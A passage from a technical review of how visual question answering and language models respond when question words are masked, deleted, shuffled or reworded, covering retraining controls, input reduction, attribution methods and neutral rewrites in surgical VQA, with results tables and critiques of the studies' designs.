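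On NLVR2, deleting prepositions and verbs at test time lowers LXMERT's accuracy by only 2.6 points, from 74.5% to 71.9%, and retraining restores 1.2 of them. Replacing the words with placeholders lowers accuracy by 1.3 points, and retraining restores none. The size of the recovery is uncertain, because chance can move scores by about half a point with a development set of about 7,000 examples, and the tables don't show the variation between training runs. But LXMERT clearly keeps most of its accuracy without these words.

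The version trained on deleted text and tested with placeholders has the lowest accuracy in the table, 71.1%, which is 2.0 points below its score on deleted text. Placeholders remove no additional words, so an unfamiliar format can evidently cause a drop of this size by itself. The ordinary version loses not much more than that when every preposition and verb is removed.

Consistency falls more than accuracy because a single wrong answer makes the whole sentence count as a failure. LXMERT was right about every pair for 819 of the 2,018 development sentences, or 40.6%, and deletion reduced this to 36.5%, a drop of 4.1 points. If a model judges each pair correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it is right about all *k* pairs with probability *p*ᵏ. With NLVR2's average of 3.6 pairs per sentence, lowering *p* from 0.745 to 0.719 lowers this probability from about 0.35 to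 about 0.31, or about 4 points. LXMERT's actual consistency is higher both before and after deletion because its errors cluster on difficult sentences, but the drop is about the same. The larger drop in consistency is therefore what the accuracy drop would produce anyway, and it isn't separate evidence that LXMERT needs the relations.

Subramanian and colleagues inferred from the larger test-time drop on GQA that its questions are more likely than NLVR2's sentences to require relational information. But a test-time drop measures how much the model relies on the deleted words. After retraining, deletion lowers accuracy by 2.0 points on GQA and 1.4 on NLVR2, so the gap between the datasets shrinks from 6.5 points to 0.6. Their conclusion that LXMERT "does not use much relational information" fits the NLVR2 results well. It is harder to defend on GQA, because the model trained on unmasked questions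 lost 9.1 points, and the experiment can't show how much of that loss came from missing relations.

### Referring expressions without relations

Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, used only masked retraining. They studied CMN and CNN+LSTM-MIL, two systems that other researchers had designed to handle relations between objects. Each system received a phrase from RefCOCOg and a set of boxes around the objects in a photograph, and had to choose the box that matched the phrase. The team trained both systems from scratch on altered phrases and tested them on phrases altered in the same way.

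| Phrase in training and testing | CMN | CNN+LSTM-MIL |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.5% | 68.4% |
| Words shuffled | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| Nouns and adjectives only | 68.7% | 64.4% |
| Nouns only | 64.2% | 59.7% |
| Adjectives only | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| No phrase | 41.1% | Not tested |

With no phrase, CMN still chose the right box 41.1% of the time, compared with 20.4% for random choice, and the right box was among its top two choices 73.1% of the time. Cirik and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's makers having described an object only if the photograph contained several objects of the same type. In a picture with two suitcases and one bench, a model can therefore rule out the bench without reading the phrase.

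The complete phrase therefore adds 29.4 points to CMN's score from the image alone, and nouns and adjectives provide 27.6 of them. Spatial information may still matter, since "left" and "right" can be nouns or adjectives and would then stay in the phrase. The nouns also stay in order, which hints at which one is the target. This may be why CMN does slightly better with nouns and adjectives in order than with every word in random order. The drops may be a little too large, because the team kept settings that other researchers had chosen for complete phrases.

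Cirik and colleagues concluded from these results that the systems don't depend strongly on the structure of the phrase. But they never tested an ordinarily trained system on altered phrases, so their experiment supports only the claim that such systems hardly need the structure to do well on RefCOCOg. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about models that see only part of their input, whose success "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it."

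Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) provided evidence on both claims in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*. They shuffled the words of RefCOCOg phrases and asked five people to find each target. At least three of the five chose the right box in 83.7% of cases, so people don't need word order for most of the phrases either. For the rest, they collected new phrases that kept most of the words but described a different object, such as "The red car behind the blue bike" in place of "The blue bike behind the red car". CMN, trained on ordinary phrases, got 68.6% on the originals and 49.5% on the rewritten ones. People got 96% of a sample of the rewritten phrases right, and a stronger model, ViLBERT, fell only from 72.0% to 70.9%, so the rewritten phrases weren't simply harder to understand. Cirik and colleagues were therefore probably right about CMN, although retraining could not have shown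 it.

Newer models may behave differently. In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) shuffled the words in phrases at test time only, for two open models released in 2025. On RefCOCOg, Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 89.9% to 75.3% and InternVL-3-14B from 88.5% to 74.9%. These drops of about 14 points are far larger than CMN's 3 points after retraining, but the models and study designs differ, so the comparison can't show which systems depend more on word order. Human accuracy is a better reference. Akula and colleagues found that people got 95–98% of ordinary phrases right, so shuffling lowered their accuracy by roughly 14 points too. The two studies did their own shuffling and scored answers differently, but their results give no sign that the newer models use word order less than people do.

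### What recovery after retraining means

When accuracy returns after retraining, the model may have become used to the altered wording, in which case the test-time drop exaggerated how much it needed the missing information. The model may also have learned new shortcuts from the remaining words. Its score is then a poor guide to what the original model was doing, because the original model didn't use those shortcuts.

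In *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested UpDown on VQA v2 questions with their words in random order. Its accuracy fell from 65.6% to 49.8%. When they trained UpDown on shuffled questions instead, it scored 64.2% on ordinary ones. LXMERT lost 8.2 points when questions were shuffled only at test time, but only 0.4 when it was trained on shuffled questions and tested on ordinary ones. So models can do almost as well on VQA v2 without learning anything from word order. The models trained on ordinary questions may have done worse on shuffled ones because they used word order when it was available, or because the shuffled text was unfamiliar.

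In the GQA experiment, the version of LXMERT trained with placeholders had the same remaining words to learn from as the version trained on deleted text. If recovery came mostly from shortcuts in those words, the placeholder version should also do well on deleted text. It gets only 52.5%, 1.9 points more than the ordinary version, while the version trained on deleted text gains 7.1. Most of the recovery therefore depends on training with the same format used at test time. This favors familiarity with the format as the explanation but doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a model could learn ones that work only when placeholders mark the gaps.

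Training on masked text can also create powerful new shortcuts. In *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, Ye and Kovashka (2021) used VCR, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about images of people, and masked words in the answer options instead of the questions. In each option they masked the one word whose loss would most mislead a trained model. The accuracy of B2T2, a model built on BERT, fell from 68.5% to 37.0%. When they trained B2T2 on options masked this way, it scored 81.4% on the masked test, well above the ordinary model's 68.5% on the original test. The retrained model scored only 64.4% on the original test.

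Familiarity with masked questions can't explain why the score recovered to 12.9 points above where it started. The masking procedure used the correct answer to choose which word to mask, so the positions of the masks probably revealed the answer. Removing a whole cue class is safer because the choice of words doesn't depend on the answer. However, placeholders still show where words were removed, and their number or position may correlate with certain answers.

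Retraining can also hide real differences between cues. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) covers a similar procedure for numerical data, called remove-and-retrain. The researchers overwrote the supposedly most important variables first and retrained the model. They expected the error to rise steeply, but it rose almost in a straight line. One possible explanation they give is that combinations of other variables could replace most of the ones they removed. In questions about images, the nouns and the image may similarly replace a masked relation, since a saddle and a rider usually suggest "on".

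If accuracy does not recover after retraining, the missing words may have been part of a shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with pairs of sentences that each contain an artificial code word. The label depends on the combination of code words, so a model given both sentences can get every answer right without understanding either, while a model given only one has no shortcut to use. The same could happen in cue masking. If "riding" in the question and a beach in the image almost always meant that the answer was "horse", deleting "riding" would break the shortcut, and retraining could not restore it. The lasting drop in accuracy would look like evidence that the questions require relational reasoning.

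Researchers can help separate these explanations by testing whether people can still answer the masked questions, and by running controls that disturb the wording without removing a cue. They can also track how quickly accuracy recovers during retraining. If a few hundred masked examples restore most of the accuracy, the model probably only had to adapt to the format. A slow recovery over many thousands of examples is more consistent with learning new correlations. Speed is only a rough guide, because a model can learn some shortcuts quickly.

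### Fine-tuning in place of retraining

Cirik and colleagues could train their systems from scratch because the systems were small, but researchers can rarely do this with today's largest models. The companies behind the leading closed models don't release their weights, and training a comparable model would cost far more than an evaluation study can spend. A team that wanted a model never trained on prepositions would also have to remove them from an enormous collection of text. Many benchmarks also provide test questions but no training questions.

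In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a method that works without separate training data. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored, so the model is never scored on questions it trained on. They use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. For the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in videos, the procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor.

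They withheld the visual input and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model, on the remaining text. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 24.7 to 42.7, so the benchmark's questions and answers contain many patterns that a model can learn without watching a video. Its score on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions, fell slightly, from 34.2 to 33.6. Yet GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images or this training, presumably because it already knew the relevant facts.

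The same procedure would work for cue masking if researchers kept the images and fine-tuned an open vision-language model on masked questions. They would also need to fine-tune a second copy on the original questions, because fine-tuning also teaches skills unrelated to missing words, such as how to format an answer. On CV-Bench, another benchmark that Brown and colleagues examined, Qwen2-7B often began its answers with a word instead of the letter of an option. They gave such answers the credit expected from a random guess, and the gain from fine-tuning was 13.1 points. If they had counted those answers as wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points, with the extra 5.3 coming from learning to answer with a letter.

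Fine-tuning also teaches a model patterns in the dataset. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. Comparing a model's scores on masked questions before and after fine-tuning would count such gains as recovery from masking. Comparing two copies of the model with equal amounts of training, one on original questions and one on masked questions, removes much of this problem. Questions about the same image should also stay in the same data split, since a model could otherwise use an answer it learned in training to answer a test question.

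A small drop in accuracy between the two copies would show that the questions don't require the missing words, even for closed models, which nobody outside the company can train. If an open model reaches 80% on masked questions, then 80% is attainable without the words. A large drop is less informative, because a stronger model might find other cues that the open model missed. Fine-tuning an open model also doesn't show what a closed model relies on. Researchers still need test-time masking for that, and it requires only the closed model's answers.

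### Masking as a training remedy

Some researchers mask words during training to make models less dependent on a few revealing words. Ye and Kovashka did this because VCR's correct option often repeats the people mentioned in the question, so a model can choose it by matching names. They replaced random words in the answer options with masks during training and gradually reduced the share:

masking ratio = initial ratio × *e*^(−decay rate × training steps)

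In one of Ye and Kovashka's best settings, masking began at 30% and fell to about 2.5% over 50,000 steps. Heavy masking at the start was meant to make the model consider whole answers, and light masking at the end brought the training text closer to the unmasked test. They used three tests to compare this schedule with constant masking: the original, the version with one key word masked, and a version in which they swapped pronouns and references to people so that matching names no longer worked. The figures for swapped references cover only questions about one person.

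| Training of B2T2 | Original test | References swapped | Key word masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 68.5% | 63.3% | 37.0% |
| Constant 5% | 69.3% | 63.9% | 48.8% |
| Constant 30% | 64.1% | 56.6% | 47.5% |
| Falling from 30% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 54.5% |

Some of the 17.5-point gain on the masked test must come from the model getting used to masks, since masking a constant 5% of words already yields a gain of 11.8 points. The test with swapped references contains no masks, so it is a fairer measure of whether the model stopped matching names. The gain is 2.6 points on that test and 1.4 points on the original test.

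Changing the order of words during training can have a larger effect on language priors. Peng and colleagues trained LXMERT on questions whose openings had been moved to the end, as in "the flower what color is?", and tested it on ordinary questions from VQA-CP v2, a version of VQA in which the common answers differ between training and test. Accuracy rose from 43.3% to 53.7%, while on VQA v2 it fell from 65.7% to 65.3%. Most of the improvement came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 46.4% to 75.2%. Accuracy on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number rose by 1.9 points.

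## How few question words a model needs

In the tests so far, researchers decided in advance which class of words to remove. They can also shorten a question step by step, checking the model's answer each time and using it to choose which words to remove. This estimates how little of the question the model needs.

These methods often count how many answers stay the same, whether or not they are correct. If a model wrongly answers "2" to both "How many zebras are there?" and "How many", its answer counts as unchanged. Shortening a question can also change a wrong answer to a correct one.

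### Cutting the question short

*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) tested three models by giving them only the beginning of each question, then adding words from left to right. The first model had no attention, the mechanism that lets a network weight some parts of its input more than others. The second had attention, and the third won that year's VQA Challenge.

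| Model | Accuracy with the full question | Final answer already given at half the question | Accuracy at half the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 54% | 40% | 37% |
| Attention | 57% | 49% | 42% |
| Challenge winner | 60% | 45% | 40% |

The last column comes from the published ratios of 68%, 74% and 67% of full accuracy. For the attention model, 49% of the answers at the halfway point matched the final answer, but accuracy was 42%. For at least 7% of the questions, therefore, the halfway answer was the same as the final answer and was wrong or only partly right.

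Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the models "jump to conclusions" and that the model without attention used the first words of a question more than the later ones. The accuracy figures support the second conclusion less strongly. That model scored 24% with the image and no question. The first half of the question added about 13 points and the second half about 17, so the later words raised accuracy at least as much as the first ones.

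An early answer isn't always a sign of a shortcut. For "What type of surface is the man standing on?", the model without attention answered "umbrellas", "shadow" and "kite" after the first three words. At "surface" it switched to "grass", the correct answer, and kept it. The remaining words added little, because a photograph of a man on a lawn has one obvious surface. For "Where is the light fixture in the photo?", the model correctly answered "bathroom" after "Where", but gave the wrong answer, "window", after the full question.

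The models settled on answers to yes-or-no questions earliest. The attention model reached its full accuracy on them after a few words, while the model without attention needed at least 35% of the question. Because these questions have two likely answers, an early guess has a good chance of matching the final one. Truncation always removes the end of the question, where English tends to put the objects and their relations, so it can't separate the effect of a word's position from that of its meaning.

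### Removing one kind of word, or one word

Agrawal and colleagues also dropped one part of speech at a time from the questions and counted how many answers stayed the same. Dropping question words such as "what" and "how" changed the most answers, and dropping pronouns changed the fewest. The order varied by question type. Adjectives mattered most for yes-or-no questions, probably because many of these are about a property, as in "Is the cup empty?" Nouns mattered most for questions with answers other than yes, no or a number. For number questions, adjectives mattered most to the model without attention, and question words mattered most to the attention model. Taggers often label the "many" in "how many" as an adjective, which may explain part of that result.

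Removing a whole class of words doesn't show which word in a given question made the difference. Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, therefore removed one word at a time and measured the change in the probability of the model's original answer. In one example, the answer was "broccoli" and the most important word in the question was "vegetable". They then calculated, for each part of speech, how often a word of that type was the most important one in its question. Because this is a rate per word, common types don't rank high just by being common. Question words ranked highest, followed by adjectives and nouns.

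Goyal and colleagues expected question words and nouns to matter most to a sensible model, so they took the result as a good sign. Other researchers have treated reliance on "what" and "how" as a weakness, since these words identify the kind of answer but not what the question is about. Both views are reasonable. A careful reader also needs to know whether to give a color or a number, so reliance on "how" is worrying only if the nouns have too little influence.

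Removing one word or phrase at a time can make useful cues look unimportant. If "small" and "to the left of the laptop" each identify the same cup, removing either one may leave the answer's probability almost unchanged, even though the model needs one of them.

### Ranking words by attribution

Attribution methods divide the credit for an answer among the words of the question. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, used one called integrated gradients. The method starts with an empty question, keeps the image, and gradually moves the numbers that represent each word toward those of the real question, adding up how strongly each one affects the answer's probability along the way:

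attribution of *xᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα

Here *F* is the probability of the answer, *x* is the real question, *x*′ is the empty one, and α runs from 0 to 1. The attributions add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the total change in probability that the question causes.

The team applied this to a model from 2017 that scored 61.1% on the original VQA validation set. They ranked words by how often each received the most credit in a question, then deleted all but the top-ranked words from every question. With only the word "color" left, the model kept more than half of its accuracy. The next five words in the ranking were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how".

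Most of the accuracy the model retained when "color" was the only word allowed had nothing to do with that word, because the model kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no words at all. It scored about 27% on empty questions and a little over 30% with "color" allowed, when any question without that word was still empty. Mudrakarta and colleagues attribute the 27% to the image, but a model that always gave a common answer such as "yes" could also score well above zero.

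Another test replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "copyrights" or "mornings". Averaged over ten such nouns, 75.6% of the originally correct answers stayed the same. This figure does not measure accuracy, because many of the new questions have no sensible answer. For example, the model correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and gave the same answer when asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

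Attributions could be misleading, so the team checked them by adding words to the questions. Accuracy fell to 32.5% when every question began with "in not many words", a phrase built from words with high attributions. It fell only to 51.3% with "tell me", whose words had low attributions. The attributions had evidently identified words with a large effect on the model's answers.

### Input reduction

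Input reduction works from the other end, by repeatedly deleting the word that seems to matter least. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced it for three tasks, one of them VQA. Let *f*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives to answer *y* for question *x*, with the image held fixed. The importance of word *i* is the probability lost by deleting it:

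*g*(*xᵢ*) = *f*(*y* | *x*) − *f*(*y* | *x* without *xᵢ*)

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the model's answer *y* to the full question.
2. Calculate the importance of every remaining word.
3. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
4. If the model still answers *y*, return to step 2. If the answer changes, put the last word back and stop.

Suppose a photograph shows a small green cup and a large white one, and the question is "What color is the small cup?" With invented probabilities, the reduction might go like this:

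| Question | Answer | Probability of "green" | Next word to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the small cup | green | 0.80 | the |
| What color is small cup | green | 0.81 | is |
| What color small cup | green | 0.80 | What |
| color small cup | green | 0.77 | cup |
| color small | green | 0.66 | small |
| color | white | 0.35 | Stop |

The result is "color small". Deleting "the" slightly raises the probability, so the word has negative importance and is removed first. The model's answer changes only when "small" is removed, because no remaining word favors the green cup over the white one.

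This example takes 20 trial deletions, six in the first round, five in the second, and so on. Feng and colleagues saved time by estimating every word's importance from a single gradient calculation, which selected the same words as trying each deletion. They also widened the search to consider deleting any of up to five low-importance words at each step, which often led to a shorter result.

Removing words shortened VQA questions to 2.3 words on average. When "What color is the flower?" was cut to "flower?", the model still answered "yellow". It also still answered "yes" when "Are the cars lights on" was cut to "cars". Across the dataset, the model was slightly more confident on the reduced questions than on the full ones.

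The model's accuracy was 61.6% on both the full and the reduced questions because the stopping rule requires every answer to stay the same. The equal accuracy is therefore not evidence of robustness. The search never uses the correct answer, so it reduces questions in the same way whether the model gets them right or wrong.

The final length also depends on how a model treats fragments. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be less certain about reduced questions while still answering ordinary ones. This raised the average reduced length from 2.30 to 2.87 words, while accuracy on full questions stayed practically the same, at 61.5%. A model can therefore seem to need more words without getting better at answering questions.

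A model that has learned to decline to answer can behave very differently. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) applies input reduction to Pythia, a model trained on VizWiz, a dataset of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Many of these questions have no answer. With about half the words removed, Pythia's accuracy fell from 53% to about 46%, and the share of questions it called unanswerable rose from 58% to 72%. Halbe regards this as a sign of robustness. However, the accuracy is hard to interpret because "unanswerable" is often the correct answer in VizWiz, and Pythia still scored 35% on empty questions.

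### One sentence, several photo pairs

A reduced question only has to preserve the model's answer for one image, which may be easy. Subramanian and colleagues set a stricter condition for LXMERT on NLVR2. They used the same reduced sentence for all its photo pairs and stopped removing words as soon as the answer for any pair changed. When the original answers include both True and False, the model can't preserve them all by always answering True.

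The researchers chose their published examples from the 819 of 2,018 sentences for which LXMERT was right about every pair, so the answers in these examples are both unchanged and correct:

| Original sentence | Reduced sentence |
|---|---|
| an image shows a man sitting in front of a computer screen | man sitting screen |
| the left and right image contains no more than three bottles of lotion | and right no more bottles lot |

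("Lot" is the first piece of "lotion", which LXMERT's tokenizer splits in two.)

The first example loses the relation "in front of", and the second loses the number. Subramanian and colleagues take the second as a sign that LXMERT ignores important words such as "three". But they also point out that the accompanying photographs can make a difficult sentence easy. If the pairs that make the lotion sentence false all show many bottles, "no more bottles" may be enough to separate them from the pairs that make it true. The reduction would then show a gap in the dataset, and LXMERT might still use "three" on photographs where the number mattered.

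### Why a search finds too few words

Input reduction looks for a short text that works, and it can succeed even if most texts of that length fail. Take an eight-word yes-or-no question, and suppose that each word on its own has a 50% chance of producing the original answer. A search that could try all eight would find at least one that works with probability

1 − (1/2)⁸ ≈ 99.6%

The search would nearly always find that the model needs only one word, even though a word picked at random would preserve the answer only half the time. With four photo pairs, a single word would have to preserve four answers, which would happen one time in 16. The search would still succeed with probability 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 40%. Grouping the pairs makes a lucky success much less likely, but a large enough search can still produce one. These figures assume that words succeed or fail independently, which is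 not quite true of real words.

The search also selects different words for each question. If "flower" is enough for one image and "color" for another, an average length of one word doesn't mean that any fixed one-word rule would work for both. It also doesn't show that the model ignores the other words when they are present. Those words may influence the answer in ways that cancel out, or repeat information that the remaining word supplies.

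Luck does not fully explain these results. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced inputs from SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, to a second model with a different design. It made the same prediction for 81.3% of them, far more than the one in three expected from guessing among three labels. The reduced texts had apparently kept words that both models associated with the answer.

A useful control is to delete words at random until the question is as short as the one with selected words. The two versions can score very differently. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) compared ways to shorten a model's input to save computation, including the common tool LLMLingua, on three sets of 500 questions about images. On one set, the score was 0.758 with the original prompts, 0.752 with the words that LLMLingua kept, and 0.498 with words kept at random. Without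 the random control, the LLMLingua result would suggest that the missing words hardly mattered.

### Current models

The classic results come from models that chose from a fixed list of answers. Today's chat models write free text, so they can ask for clarification or comment on the broken wording. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested such models with increasingly strict word filters. It used no images, so it measures how language models handle missing words but not how much a picture can make up for them.

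The filters use part-of-speech tags, and each one removes words from the output of the one before. Applied to the earlier question about the cup, they give:

| Level | What remains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything | What color is the small cup to the left of the laptop? |
| 1 | Everything except articles, prepositions, conjunctions, particles and modal verbs | What color is small cup left laptop? |
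| 2 | Nouns, verbs and numbers | color is cup left laptop |
| 3 | Nouns and numbers | color cup left laptop |
| 4 | The first 15 tokens of level 3 | color cup left laptop |

The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B, a small DeepSeek-R1 model, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model used here without images. (The published list of model versions gives an August 2025 release of GPT-5 for "GPT-5.4".) The 11,465 test items came from five benchmarks: GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), and three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. These are some of the accuracies:

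| Model and benchmark | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GSM8K | 90.8% | 82.8% | 41.5% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 89.8% | 74.4% | 22.1% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GSM8K | 77.4% | 46.8% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, BoolQ | 81.5% | 74.1% | 35.7% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BoolQ | 77.4% | 60.9% | 15.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Removing function words lowered GPT-4o's score by 15 points on GSM8K and 7 on BoolQ, and keeping only nouns, verbs and numbers lowered its scores far more. This is unsurprising for arithmetic, because a problem about eggs that someone eats, bakes with and sells can't be solved if many of its words are removed and there is no image to supply the missing facts.

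Missing information can't fully explain the lowest scores. Random guessing on BoolQ would be right about half the time, yet GPT-4o scored 5.7% at level 3. Adeyemi and colleagues used a program to extract each answer and counted a response as wrong if the program found none. They also reduced the maximum response length from 400 tokens at level 0 to 20 at level 4, so a model that began with an explanation could run out of space before answering. Similar problems affected even complete questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.4% on unaltered GSM8K questions in this test, but 95.1% on the same questions when the instructions asked for reasoning and a clearly marked final answer. The accuracy drops from these filters therefore reflect both missing information and answers that the program couldn't extract.

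No published study seems to measure how few question words current vision-language models need when they are also given the image. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a related method to test whether attributions are accurate. It ranks the input tokens by attribution and disables them in up to 20 groups, blurring parts of the image and replacing question tokens with padding. Because its tests alter either the image alone or the image and question together, they can't isolate the effect of the question's words.

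*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tests something closer to truncation by giving vision-language models a question in parts over several turns. When the parts were text, the models answered correctly on 34% of first attempts, 51% of sixth attempts and 26% of tenth attempts. The early rise is consistent with the models using information in the added parts. The later fall may occur because long exchanges make the models less accurate, or because only the hardest questions lead to a tenth attempt.

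## Replacing or adding words instead of deleting them

Deleting a word removes information and often breaks the sentence as well. Researchers can keep the sentence whole by editing it in other ways. A neutral rewrite replaces a revealing word with a vaguer reference, a contrary word changes the correct answer, and an added word should leave the answer alone. Take again the photograph with a small green cup and a large white cup to the left of a laptop and a small red cup to its right, and suppose that all the cups are ceramic:

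| Change | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | What color is the small cup to the left of the laptop? | Green |
| Neutral rewrite | What color is the small object to the left of the laptop? | Green |
| Contrary word | What color is the small cup to the right of the laptop? | Red |
| Added word | What color is the small ceramic cup to the left of the laptop? | Green |

A model that relies on the word "cup" may fail on the neutral rewrite, although a person would not. A model that ignores "left" and "right" gives the same answer to the original and the contrary version, so it gets at least one wrong. If adding "ceramic" changes a model's answer, the model is reacting to a word that does not change the correct answer.

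### Neutral rewrites in questions about surgery

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SurgCheck*, used neutral rewrites to test models on 1,933 frames from videos of keyhole gallbladder operations, with 29,635 original questions and answers. A typical question is "What action is the bipolar performing?" A bipolar is an instrument that seals tissue with electric current, so its name alone suggests the answer. The rewrite says "tool" instead and identifies the tool in one of four ways:

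- a red box around it
- a red arrow pointing to it
- its position, such as "bottom-right of the image"
- a description, such as "the tool used by the operator's right hand"

Five of the eight question types have rewrites. These five ask about the instrument, its action, its target, a combination of these, or where one anatomical structure lies relative to another. The other three don't name anything revealing, so their wording is the same in both versions. An average over all eight types would therefore understate the drop among the questions that changed.

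The researchers first tested four models without training them on these operations. GPT-5-mini graded the free-text answers from 1 to 5, and a grade of at least 4 counted as correct.

| Model, not fine-tuned | Mean grade, original | Mean grade, neutral | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoChat | 2.01 | 1.90 | 18.24% | 16.40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.22 | 2.10 | 28.06% | 24.62% |
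| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 2.18 | 2.10 | 23.08% | 22.72% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 2.04 | 2.05 | 20.59% | 21.74% |

They then fine-tuned these models and a fifth, PitVQA-Net, on questions in the original wording. EndoChat and PitVQA-Net are specialized surgical models. The fine-tuned models gave one-word answers, which counted as correct only if they matched the reference exactly. The table also gives F1, which the researchers used because some answers are much more common than others.

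| Model, fine-tuned | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, neutral | F1, original | F1, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitVQA-Net | 74.05% | 66.81% | 72.68 | 64.98 |
| EndoChat | 62.41% | 55.19% | 59.28 | 51.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.40% | 66.74% | 44.83 | 35.25 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 71.19% | 63.19% | 46.83 | 35.87 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 77.64% | 73.94% | 56.89 | 51.18 |

Every fine-tuned model's accuracy was 3.7 to 8.0 points lower on the neutral questions. F1 fell most for questions about actions and targets and hardly at all for questions about where one structure lies relative to another. Of the four ways of identifying the tool, boxes and arrows led to the largest drops, positions to smaller ones, and descriptions to the smallest.

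Shin and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision with the original wording but no image. Its score on action questions fell only from 79.4 to 72.6, compared with 29.7 when it had the image and neutral wording. On target questions, its score fell from 52.6 to 47.8 without the image and to 36.9 with neutral wording. On the other two types they report, removing the image lowered the score more than neutral wording did. The model scored 11.1 without the image and 20.3 with neutral wording on questions about relative location, and 6.4 and 16.5 on questions that combine instrument, action and target.

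### Does the gap come from the missing names?

Shin and colleagues interpret the gap between the two versions as reliance on linguistic shortcuts. But they fine-tuned the models only on the original wording, so the neutral questions both omit the instrument names and use phrasing the models were not trained on.

Rewording a question can greatly lower a model's score even when the names remain. In *When to Trust the Answer*, Carlini, Pierantozzi and colleagues (2025) reworded all 35 questions in EndoVis18-VQA, a dataset of kidney operations. For example, "Where is clip applier located?" became "Where is the clip applier currently positioned within the surgical field?" They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's word sequence reappears in the model's answer. PitVQA (called PitVQA-Net in SurgCheck), which had been trained on the original wording, fell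 from 0.784 to 0.468. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had not, fell only from 0.387 to 0.325.

ROUGE-L can also fall when a model phrases a correct answer differently from the reference answer. In *SurgViVQA*, Drago, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore checked whether answers to the same reworded questions contained the correct surgical term.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded, names kept |
|---|---|---|
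| PitVQA, fine-tuned | 40.35% | 9.73% |
| InternVL3, fine-tuned | 70.31% | 56.42% |
| InternVL3, not fine-tuned | 32.21% | 21.99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, not fine-tuned | 51.22% | 46.90% |

The fine-tuned InternVL3 lost 13.9 points even though the questions kept every instrument name, a larger drop than any model had in SurgCheck. The datasets and the amount of rewording differ, so we can't subtract one drop from the other. But unfamiliar phrasing alone could produce a gap as large as SurgCheck's. InternVL3 also lost 10.2 points without fine-tuning, so narrow training isn't the only reason a model may be sensitive to wording.

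The test without images is better evidence for a shortcut because it keeps the familiar wording. LLaVA-OneVision answered most action questions correctly without the image, so it must have relied mostly on the text. The drop to 29.7 with the neutral wording is harder to interpret. LLaVA-OneVision may be unable to recognize the action in the image, or it may not have learned to interpret questions about a tool in a red box. Fine-tuning a second copy on neutral questions would help distinguish these possibilities. The results by question type somewhat favor the shortcut explanation, since questions about relative location also have new phrasing and their scores fell little, but those scores were already too low to fall much.

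The models that weren't fine-tuned allow a fairer comparison of the two wordings, because they hadn't been trained on this dataset's questions in either wording. Shin and colleagues write that performance "consistently decreases" in this test as well, but PaliGemma2's accuracy rose from 20.59% to 21.74%, and LLaVA-OneVision's fell by only 0.36 points. These small changes don't rule out either shortcuts or unfamiliar phrasing as an explanation for the fine-tuned models' results, because fine-tuning teaches a model both the dataset's usual pairings of instruments and actions and its original wording.

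The red boxes and arrows are also a problem because they change the image. Shin and colleagues describe the images in each pair as identical, but don't specify whether the images for the original questions have the same marks. If they don't, the neutral version differs in both text and image. Even if both images in a pair are marked, comparing a red box with a verbal description still means comparing different images.

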